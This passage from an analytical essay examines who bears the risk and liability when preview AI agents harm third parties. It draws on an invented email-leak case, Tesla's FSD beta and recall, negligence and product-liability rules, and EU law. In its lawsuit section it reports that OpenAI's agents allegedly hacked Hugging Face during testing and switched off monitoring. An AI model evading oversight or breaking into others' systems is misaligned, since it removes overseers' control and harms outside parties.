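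But some losses don't give the marketplace a valid objection. Hausman said at the workshop that it may sometimes be a good thing if research drives a bad restaurant out of business. If a marketplace loses advertising income because agents find better prices elsewhere, it has lost to competition, and developers don't need its permission to cause that kind of loss. Its complaint is much stronger when agents place false orders, send fake enquiries or take up staff time.

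The buyer has the weakest objection of the three as long as he knows that he is writing to an AI agent. He chose to reply, he can stop, and he can ask to see the bicycle before he pays. If the agent conceals that it is an AI, he is less protected, because he can't guard against the particular mistakes that agents make.

Ana can't remove Ben's objection by accepting the risk for him. A parent may accept some risks for a child because the parent has authority over the child and a duty to look after its interests. Ana has no such authority over Ben, and she has a conflict of interest, since she saves time by exposing him to the risk. She has a right to use her own mailbox, and requiring her to get every correspondent's permission before searching it would be too much. But that right justifies only the uses of his messages that he could reasonably expect from a friend.

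Thiessen, in work on health research at Harvard, discusses risks that one person can't accept without imposing them on several others. She suggests that the people affected should deliberate together to make such risks legitimate. This could work for five colleagues who share a mailbox, but is hardly practical for everyone who has written to Ana over ten years.

Ana can take precautions to protect Ben, even though she can't consent for him. At the workshop, Resnik gave the example of patients who receive radioactive iodine, whom researchers can instruct on how to avoid exposing other people on the way home. He wondered whether it was right to give participants this responsibility. With agents, it seems right to ask Ana to exclude a folder of private letters, but wrong to blame her if the agent opens it anyway.

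### Whether someone without an agent gains anything

An outsider who never uses an agent may still gain a little. Ana might answer Ben's emails sooner because she has more free time, and shops might pass on some of their savings. A preview could benefit Ben more by making later agents safer, including those that will handle his messages.

Whether the preview benefits Ben depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose it exposes him to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak, and what the developer learns from it reduces the chance of a leak from next year's agents from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If those agents would have arrived anyway, the preview lowers his total risk from 5 to 4 in 100,000. If they arrive only because the preview succeeded, his risk rises from zero to 4 in 100,000. A developer that plans to sell next year's agents can't fairly claim that the reduction from 5 to 4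 is a favour to him.

When several developers compete, the first comparison is partly right, because one company's restraint would not keep agents out of Ana's mailbox. But then Ben benefits from the lessons only if they reach the other companies, so a developer that relies on this argument has a reason to publish its failures as well as its success rates.

### What could stand in for consent

Consent lets a person find out about a risk, refuse it, bargain over it and decide for herself whether it is worthwhile. No substitute does all of this, but each of the measures below does some of it.

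| Measure | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that an agent is acting | The recipient did not know and could not take care. | Knowing about a risk is not the same as accepting it, and Ben receives no message in which to learn of it. |
| A working opt-out | The outsider had no way to refuse. | Most people will not know that they can opt out, and their silence is not agreement. |
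| Limits on irreversible actions | Money cannot repair some losses. | The agent still reads private messages and can still cause smaller losses. |
| Notification after harm | The victim could not seek help or make a claim. | The harm has already happened, and the developer may not detect it. |
| A compensation fund | A few outsiders pay for the users' gains. | Payment is not permission, and some victims never come forward. |
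| Outside review | The developer judged a risk from which it profits. | The reviewers' approval is not the outsider's approval. |

Disclosure takes little effort and works best for the buyer. One sentence at the start of the first message would let him ask for a person or leave. It would be more useful if it also included the developer's name and a way to report mistakes.

An opt-out for Ben would need a list that all developers used. He could register his email address, and agents would skip or protect messages from it. But this raises what Fernandez Lynch described at the workshop as one of the hardest problems, whether a known third party should be able to stop someone else from joining a study. If Ben could prevent any agent from reading Ana's mail, he would have a veto over how she used her own records. A more moderate rule would let him stop agents from passing on his words but not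 from searching them.

An opt-out also works only if people can use it without giving up something important. Mollen considers people who live in homes that also serve as laboratories, and asks whether what they would lose by withdrawing amounts to a penalty. Ben would face a milder version of this problem if his only way to avoid agents were to stop emailing his friends.

The case for limits on irreversible actions is especially strong because it doesn't depend on outsiders knowing anything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that goes beyond what anyone could realistically repair. A developer could follow this principle by letting an agent draft messages freely but requiring the user to read any that contain another person's address or health information before they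 are sent. Infection studies can take a similar precaution. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers can avoid seeking outsiders' consent by isolating participants until they are no longer contagious, which brings the risk to others close to zero. Isolation is a serious burden for participants, whereas Ana would only have to read a message before it went out.

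Notification can itself do harm. Telling Ben that a stranger has read about his health also reveals that Ana used an agent, and may frighten him about a message that the buyer has already deleted. SACHRP recognises that telling outsiders about a risk may sometimes harm the research subject. After an actual leak, though, Ben's claim to know outweighs Ana's embarrassment, because he may need to take precautions at home.

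A fund could pay victims without requiring each of them to prove negligence. In the invented case, it would need about $50,000, plus a margin because actual losses will vary by chance. If only one victim in ten made a claim, the fund would pay out about $5,000 and leave 90 people with nothing. The developer should not keep the remaining $45,000, but could spend it on finding the other victims, for example by checking large or unusual orders with the shops that received them.

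Outside review is useful mainly for judging whether the other measures are good enough. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* proposes external advisory committees for social scientists who help design the programmes they study, on the ground that they share responsibility for the harm. A similar committee for AI agents could include people from booking services, software projects and medical privacy groups.

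Consultation would have to start early. James Lavery, a specialist in global health ethics, complained at the OHRP workshop that researchers often consult people only after fixing the plan and the budget, when they can no longer change much in response. Hausman doubted how far consultation could help, because some communities have nobody who can speak for them. The people who have written to Ana are such a community. They have never met and don't know that they have anything in common, so a committee member they hadn't chosen would have to represent their interests.

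## Public beta testing as a comparison

Software companies have tried out unfinished products on the public for decades without advisory committees or compensation funds, and few people have thought this wrong. A developer can therefore defend an agent preview by calling it a beta test. In a beta test, people outside the company use a product that has most of its planned features but still contains faults, so that the company can find those faults before general release. (An alpha test comes earlier and normally takes place inside the company.)

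Suppose Ana volunteers to test a new version of a word processor. She knows that it may crash, and if it ruins a document, the loss is mostly hers. If she saves a copy every evening, she can't lose more than a day's work. After a few months the company releases a finished version and the test ends. This arrangement seems unobjectionable, and people can judge that without a review board.

### Closed, open and indefinite betas

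In a closed beta the company chooses the testers, as Anthropic did for its browser agent. In an open beta anyone may join, as with the public beta of the Mac OS X operating system that Apple sold in September 2000. An indefinite beta has no planned end. Google kept Gmail in beta until July 2009, more than five years after launching it, although millions of people relied on it by then.

A closed beta lets the company limit the number of testers and choose people who can cope with faults. In an open beta, it gives up most of that control, and if the beta is indefinite, the company also doesn't promise a finished product. A company may have a financial reason to keep the preview label if its terms limit its liability more tightly for previews, as Anthropic's do for business customers.

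### A word processor and an agent

| | Beta of a word processor | Preview of an agent connected to email |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Mostly the tester | The user, and everyone whose messages, sites or accounts the agent reaches |
| Can the harm be undone? | Usually, from a backup | Often for files and settings, but not for a message that someone has read |
| How do faults come to light? | The tester sees them, and the program may report crashes itself | The user sees some errors in her own tasks, but may miss those that affect other people |
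| Must the company tell anyone outside? | Normally not | Normally not, though privacy law may cover some leaks |
| Does the test end? | Yes, with a finished release, unless the beta is indefinite | Sometimes in name, while the developer keeps changing the agent |

Ordinary betas can also harm outsiders. During its beta, Gmail stored emails from people who had never signed up for it, and a bug could have lost someone's job application. But Gmail sent what its users wrote to the addresses they chose, while an agent can decide what to send and sometimes who receives it. An agent can therefore harm other people through mistakes that a mail program can't make.

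Backups protect only what belongs to the tester, so if an agent emptied Ana's mailbox, a copy would help her but not Ben.

In both cases, the company normally has no duty to tell anyone outside it about a fault. This matters a great deal to Ben but little to the word processor's user, who already knows the document is lost.

The end of a test also gives users less assurance about an agent than about a word processor, which will probably work tomorrow as it does today. A developer can replace the model inside a finished agent, and the new version may be less safe in some respects, as ChatGPT agent was when it succeeded Operator.

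The comparison with public beta testing therefore justifies a preview's risks to users like Ana much better than its risks to third parties like Ben. Driver-assistance software is a closer parallel because companies have tested it on public roads, where pedestrians and other drivers share the risk.

### How Tesla opened its beta

Tesla released its "Full Self-Driving" beta in October 2020 to a limited number of employees and customers. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets, but the driver must watch it constantly and be ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, pointed out in a letter to Tesla that people were using this "beta" on public roads (NHTSA (2021)).

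About 2,000 employees and enthusiasts tested the software for nearly a year, according to Covering Companies (2021). Consumer Reports quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warning about one version that "there will be unknown issues, so please be paranoid". This was good advice for drivers, but cyclists sharing the road with them would not have received it.

In autumn 2021 Tesla allowed more owners who had paid for the feature to request access, and gave each a safety score out of 100 based on their driving. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021) quotes Musk's plan to admit about 1,000 owners with perfect scores, wait several days "to see how it goes", and then admit those with lower scores.

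Choosing careful drivers protected bystanders as well as testers, and agent developers could do the same by first admitting users who read what they approve. But a pause of several days reveals only common faults. If 1,000 drivers each covered 30 miles a day for five days, they would drive 150,000 miles. A fault that causes a crash once in a million miles would have about a 14 percent chance of causing a crash over that distance.

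Tesla later dropped the score requirement. InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta Regardless Of Safety* reported that any owner in North America who had bought the option, which by then cost $15,000, could request the beta. By the end of 2022 Tesla had released it to about 400,000 customers, about 200 times the number in the first year. In its *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* (2023), Tesla recorded $324 million in revenue from the wide release of software it was still testing on the road, and expected nearly $1 billion more as it delivered updates.

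### What the regulator could demand

Tesla had less freedom than an agent developer has to decide who heard about its faults. In October 2021 NHTSA ordered the company to hand over its testers' non-disclosure agreements after reports that the agreements discouraged them from describing the software negatively. The agency relies on drivers' complaints to find defects, and called any agreement that might deter them "unacceptable". Tesla faced fines of up to $22,992 a day if it didn't answer.

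A carmaker must also report to NHTSA when it fixes a safety defect through a software update, as Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* explains. An agent developer can usually fix a leak like Ben's without telling anyone that it happened.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report serious crashes. For software that a driver must supervise, companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They must report within five days of learning of the crash. NHTSA publishes most of the information, and anyone who sees a safety problem can report it directly to the agency.

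Before the order, carmakers had to report a death only if someone claimed a defect was involved. They reported quarterly and did not have to identify cars with driver-assistance software, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The situation with agents is roughly the same now, since developers depend heavily on complaints.

The data reported under the order are incomplete. A carmaker may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and a company with better data links to its cars may appear to have more crashes because it learns of more. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so the totals don't give a crash rate.

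### The recall of February 2023

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned that the beta could drive through certain intersections on a yellow light that was about to change, stop too briefly at some stop signs, adjust its speed poorly where the limit changed, and go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to recall 362,758 cars. It planned to correct the software over the internet, so owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere.

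Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists 18 warranty claims that might be related and states that the company knew of no injuries or deaths. Tesla received the earliest claim in May 2019, before the beta existed, so the count is imprecise. The recall is therefore not evidence that the beta hurt anyone.

The case shows the value of an outside tester. Michigan Public (2023) reported that NHTSA had found the problem in its own tests. Tesla had hundreds of thousands of drivers using the software and may well have known about these manoeuvres from its own data, but it did not consider them a defect that required a recall. A beta can give a company plenty of information, but someone still has to decide whether a fault is serious enough to correct, and the company is not a neutral judge.

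InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* (2022) describes an email in which NHTSA told the company that it owned a Tesla and had tried to earn a good safety score, but still hadn't been able to get the beta.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known lawsuit over a bystander's death concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, not the Full Self-Driving beta. On 25 April 2019, about 18 months before Tesla released the beta, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

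In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). This is consistent with *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), in which the Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla's appeal and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla objected that the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility from the first day.

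The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the compensation here means Tesla's $43 million, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

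The victims' side argues that Tesla misled the driver, McGee, about how safe Autopilot was (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

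Business groups told the court that the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and one verdict can't show which is larger.

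The jurors in this case held a company partly responsible to a bystander even though the user had been careless and had accepted the blame. The appeal could still overturn the verdict, and the case doesn't decide anything about beta tests. Whether jurors could reach the same result in a case about an AI agent depends on liability law.

In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the federal board that investigates transport accidents, criticised Tesla for offering its beta to more drivers before it had fixed "the very design shortcomings" implicated in fatal Autopilot crashes in Florida and California (Insurance Journal (2021)). Her objection would apply equally to a developer that opened a new agent to the public while its previous one still leaked email.

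### Where the road is a poor guide

Road testing takes place within an existing system for handling accidents. A crash is hard to miss, the victims usually know who hit them, and police often record the crash. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, so an injured pedestrian may be able to claim without proving anything about the software. NHTSA can also run its own tests on a car and press for a recall.

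Ben has almost none of this, and Ana probably has no insurance that covers a leak. A developer that cites Tesla's 400,000 drivers as a precedent for its own release must therefore also mention the reporting duties and the recall.

But the same comparison can favour the developer. Most agent errors don't injure anyone, and a mistaken restaurant order is far less serious than a death. If the public tolerates unfinished driving software on its streets, it should presumably tolerate an unfinished assistant in a mailbox. Reporting also takes time. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with its order, and a duty to report every misdirected message could take far longer.

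This is a good argument for lighter rules, since it would be unreasonable to require the same proof of safety for a calendar assistant as for a car. But the benefits of agents are also smaller, because they mostly save time, while driver assistance might save lives. Some agent errors could also be dangerous, such as the medication reminder that Operator set for the wrong date. The claim that agents do little harm rests mainly on the errors that people have noticed. The argument also assumes that Tesla's beta was acceptable, which Homendy doubted.

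NHTSA's order suggests a reasonable compromise, because it doesn't require a report of a scraped bumper when a driver was supervising. A similar rule for agents could exempt a mistaken pizza order but cover leaked health information, home addresses sent to strangers, large unauthorised payments and permanently deleted records. Developers should also report how many tasks their agents had carried out, so that outsiders could calculate an incident rate, which they can't do with the crash data.

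## Who is liable when a preview agent causes harm

To get compensation, Ben would have to sue somebody or have a strong enough claim that somebody agreed to settle, because a duty to report leaks would not pay him anything. When Dickinson Wright reviewed the law in November 2026, the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so Ben would have to rely on older rules that courts and legislatures made for careless drivers, faulty products, employees and hackers.

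### What Ben would have to prove

Ben's most natural claim is negligence. Under American law, he would generally have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, that he would not have been harmed otherwise, that the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness, and that the law gives damages for his kind of loss (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

Judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L. Suppose the agent leaks a private thread once in 100,000 tasks and the average leak costs the victim $10,000. P × L is then 10 cents per task. A screen that shows Ana the message before it goes out takes her five seconds, which are worth less than 2 cents if five minutes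 of her time are worth $1. Under this formula, the developer is careless if it leaves the screen out.

Ben's bigger difficulty is the kind of loss he suffered. American courts often refuse to make a careless party pay a stranger for purely financial loss, or for distress without physical injury. Privacy law doesn't help him much either. A claim for public disclosure of private facts normally requires a wide audience, and the agent told only one buyer. A claim for intrusion requires a deliberate intrusion. Ben's case would be much stronger if the leak led to an injury, for instance because a violent former partner got his address.

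In a product liability claim, the court looks at the agent more than at the developer's conduct. Ben would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect harmed him. If he blames the design, many courts also want him to show a reasonable alternative, such as an agent that answers the buyer's question without attaching the thread. Robin Feldman, a law professor who discussed a lawsuit over ChatGPT's legal guidance with the Daily Journal, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. In Ben's case, removing the agent's ability to send email would have prevented the leak, but few people would want an agent without it.

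Bystanders, as well as buyers, can bring such claims. California's Supreme Court allowed this in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because bystanders have no chance to inspect a product before it hurts them. Whether an AI system counts as a product is less certain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, without finding the company liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in autumn 2025, would settle the question by classing AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. But product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, so the nature of Ben's loss would still be a problem.

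A pending case may show how far a developer is liable to people who never used its product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman's lawsuit against OpenAI. Her former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Like Ben, she was harmed by someone else's use of the product. But her former boyfriend meant to hurt her, which gives OpenAI an argument it would not have in Ben's case.

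### Acting through a machine

Ben could also argue that whoever uses an agent is responsible for what it does. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, partly supports him. According to Dickinson Wright, it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On this view, Ana's agent is more like her telephone than her secretary, and Ana is legally the sender of the thread.

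The principle helps recipients. If Ana's agent orders a meal, the restaurant can usually hold her to the order even though no person reviewed it, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that electronic agents make. A deployer is in much the same position as Ana. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer to a passenger. The principle helps Ben less, because his claim would be against Ana, who may have little money.

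To hold the developer liable, the injured person might compare the agent to an employee. An employer has to pay for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer was careful. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 percent. The comparison is appealing because the developer trains the agent and can correct it. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has done something legally wrong, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a program to be careless. The developer could also reply that the agent was working for the user.

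California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person, such as the user, shares the fault.

Anti-hacking law is Ben's least promising route. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorization, but Ana gave the agent permission to read her mailbox. The act also requires $5,000 of loss, which mostly means the cost of investigating a breach and restoring systems, so Ben's distress or moving costs would probably not count. Dickinson Wright identifies intent as the weak point even where an agent has broken in, since the company that runs it may not have known. Hugging Face could easily show that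 it spent money dealing with OpenAI's agents, but it would have more trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI meant them to get in.

### When a warning becomes evidence

A preview warning can protect the developer against a user's claim that nobody told her about the risk, and a jury may blame her more if she ignored the warning. But the developer can't argue that a third party who never saw the warning accepted the risk.

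The same warning can help Ben, because he has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. A notice that the agent "can make mistakes" proves hardly anything, but a specific warning to Ana that it sometimes forwards a whole thread in answer to a simple question would help Ben show the jury that the developer knew about his kind of accident before it happened. System cards are even better evidence. OpenAI reported in its system card for Operator that the agent had emailed the wrong person in a test, so it could hardly have claimed afterwards that a misdirected email was unforeseeable.

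Lawyers already use developers' disclosures against them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own reports that its agents had switched off monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Four days earlier, several nonprofits had asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, arguing that the companies can't prevent catastrophes that their own executives predict (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026).

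These are only allegations, and an executive's prediction about the end of humanity is weak evidence that his company foresaw a specific harm such as a leaked email. A specific test result would be much stronger evidence, which could give developers a reason to test less or to keep quiet about what they find. The law reduces that incentive somewhat, because a claimant can usually succeed by showing that the developer *should* have known about a fault, and avoiding testing may by itself look careless.

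Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also protects developers that correct their mistakes. Ben could not use a later fix to prove that the developer had been negligent or that the earlier agent was defective. Without this rule, a developer might hesitate to repair a preview while someone was suing over it. But the rule generally doesn't cover the test results and incident reports that led to the fix, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise engineers to write less down.

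### Ben's $10,000

Suppose Ben gets past all these obstacles and a jury values his loss at $10,000. The jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the developer, 40 percent on Ana, who has no money, and 10 percent on Ben because, in this version, Ana had mentioned the agent to him and he kept sending her private news.

Ben can't recover the $1,000 that matches his own fault. Whether he recovers the other $9,000 depends on who bears the risk that Ana can't pay. Some states apply several liability, under which each party owes only its own share, so Ben gets $5,000 from the developer but not Ana's $4,000. Under joint and several liability, he may collect the whole $9,000 from either of them, so he can get it all from the developer.

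| Rule | Ben receives | Ben bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A party owes for others only if its own fault is at least 51 percent | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The developer and Ben divide Ana's unpaid share in proportion to their fault | $8,333 | $1,667 |
| Joint and several liability | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| A victim with any fault recovers nothing | $0 | $10,000 |

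Under the 51 percent rule, moving one percentage point of fault from Ana to the developer, so that the developer bears 51 percent and Ana 39, would raise Ben's recovery from $5,000 to $9,000. When the developer and Ben divide Ana's share, they split it in the ratio of 50 to 10, so the developer pays $3,333 of her $4,000 and Ben absorbs $667. The harshest rule, contributory negligence, survives in a few states, including Maryland and Virginia.

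In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, but each owes only its own share for distress. If $6,000 of Ben's loss were financial and $4,000 were distress, the developer would owe 90 percent of the financial loss ($5,400) and 50 percent of the distress loss ($2,000), for a total of $7,400.

An indemnity from Ana affects only what she owes the developer afterwards, not these figures. If the developer has paid Ben $9,000 under joint and several liability, it could usually ask Ana for her $4,000 even without an indemnity. With an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, read literally, it could ask for all $9,000, including the $5,000 that the jury attributed to the developer itself, plus its legal fees. Courts may refuse to read such a clause so broadly. If they did enforce it, Ana would be too poor to pay now, but she could still owe the money for years.

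The indemnity could hurt Ben indirectly if Ana had a little money. Suppose she has $4,000 and each party owes only its own share. Ben should get $5,000 from the developer and $4,000 from Ana. But if the developer enforced its indemnity first, it could take her $4,000 to reimburse itself for most of what it had paid Ben, and he would get only the developer's $5,000.

The damages cap in Ana's terms doesn't reduce Ben's claim either, because he never agreed to it. Ben, an outsider, could therefore end up with better legal protection than Ana, the user. But he still has to discover the leak and prove his case, and Ana is the one who has the agent's records.

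A warning to Ana could also reduce the amount Ben receives, even though he never read it. If the jury moved 20 points of fault from the developer to Ana because of the warning, the shares would be 30, 60 and 10 percent. Where each party owes only its own share, Ben would receive $3,000 instead of $5,000.

### How jurors move blame off the machine

The shares of fault in Ben's case are invented, but real jurors would have to set them, and they might be tempted to blame the agent. A court can't assign the agent any fault because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested who gets that blame instead.

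Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person read two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data without asking. The others involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan. Participants learned simple tests for legal fault, then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that operated it). The researchers then told participants that the AI system could not bear fault and had them divide it again among the other three.

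Before that instruction, 69 of 190 participants who passed the attention checks (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so in about two fifths of the judgments on the manuscript and the deleted data, but less often in the other two cases, where the deployer in the story did nothing to cause the harm.

The researchers then examined the 97 judgments in which somebody had blamed the system. If the deployer had taken over all the system's fault, the victim's and the user's shares would have stayed the same. In 71 of the 97 (73 percent), part of the fault went to the victim, the user or both. But this measure also counts jurors as shifting blame if they merely scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100 percent. Allowing for such scaling, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

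The shift could be costly for Ben. Suppose a juror at first puts 40 percent of the fault on the developer, 30 percent on Ana, 10 percent on Ben and 20 percent on the agent. Ana again has no money.

| Who takes the agent's 20 percent | Developer / Ana / Ben | Ben receives if each owes its own share | Ben receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 60 / 30 / 10 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
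| Everyone, in proportion | 50 / 37.5 / 12.5 | $5,000 | $8,750 |
| Ana | 40 / 50 / 10 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Ben | 40 / 30 / 30 | $4,000 | $7,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. As the table shows, this would protect Ben completely if blame moved from the agent to Ana, but not if it moved to him. In the study, blame moved to the victim alone in 23 of the 97 judgments.

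Jurors might invent fault for a rich company if they knew that it could end up paying for everybody. In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold, and a calculator showed them what their percentages meant in dollars. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned about rules without one. Across all the rules, learning about a threshold raised the share of judgments on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but the effect for each single rule was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One participant raised a company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent on the assumption that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although there was no such promise in the story.

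The study's participants read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. All participants learned that the system could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers change when they simply repeat the task. How much of the system's blame belongs to the deployer is also debatable, particularly in the two stories where the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. The researchers use full transfer as a reference point but don't commit to it. The findings that people blame software and that the deployer doesn't always inherit the blame seem fairly safe, but the exact percentages would probably differ in a courtroom.

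### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to victims. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link, whichever is likely.

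Under its provisions, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe, and a developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes a victim. The developer's liability stays the same if a third party such as Ana contributed to the harm, but a court may reduce it if the victim was also at fault. On Ben's figures, the developer would owe him the equivalent of $9,000.

However, the directive covers only some losses. People can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs from a shared folder, that person could claim. Only natural persons can claim, so the marketplace could not. Ben could claim only if the leak made him ill or caused another of these harms, since privacy violations and purely financial losses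 don't qualify by themselves. He might do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for distress as well as financial loss if an organisation handles their data unlawfully. He would still have to prove the violation and the damage.

A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Developers of previews may well rely on this, because they release agents partly to find defects they can't find otherwise. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so the defence fails if another company's published tests would have revealed the defect. Countries may withdraw the defence for some kinds of product.

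Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If Ben's country missed that deadline, he generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. OpenAI opened dots to subscribers in the European Economic Area a week before it, so lawyers may argue about which rules cover the first users. An update that substantially changed the agent would count as a new product.

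In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Third parties whose losses aren't covered by the product rules therefore still have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

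### A bill in Congress and three lawsuits

American politicians have focused on hacking. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend provisions of the federal anti-hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

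The bill would ease the problem of intent, because a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to break in. Users could also be liable. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described liability for people who deploy agents recklessly. The bill would do little for Ben, since his leak involved no hacking. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

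Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September over the Hugging Face hack. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" and was still contesting it in November.

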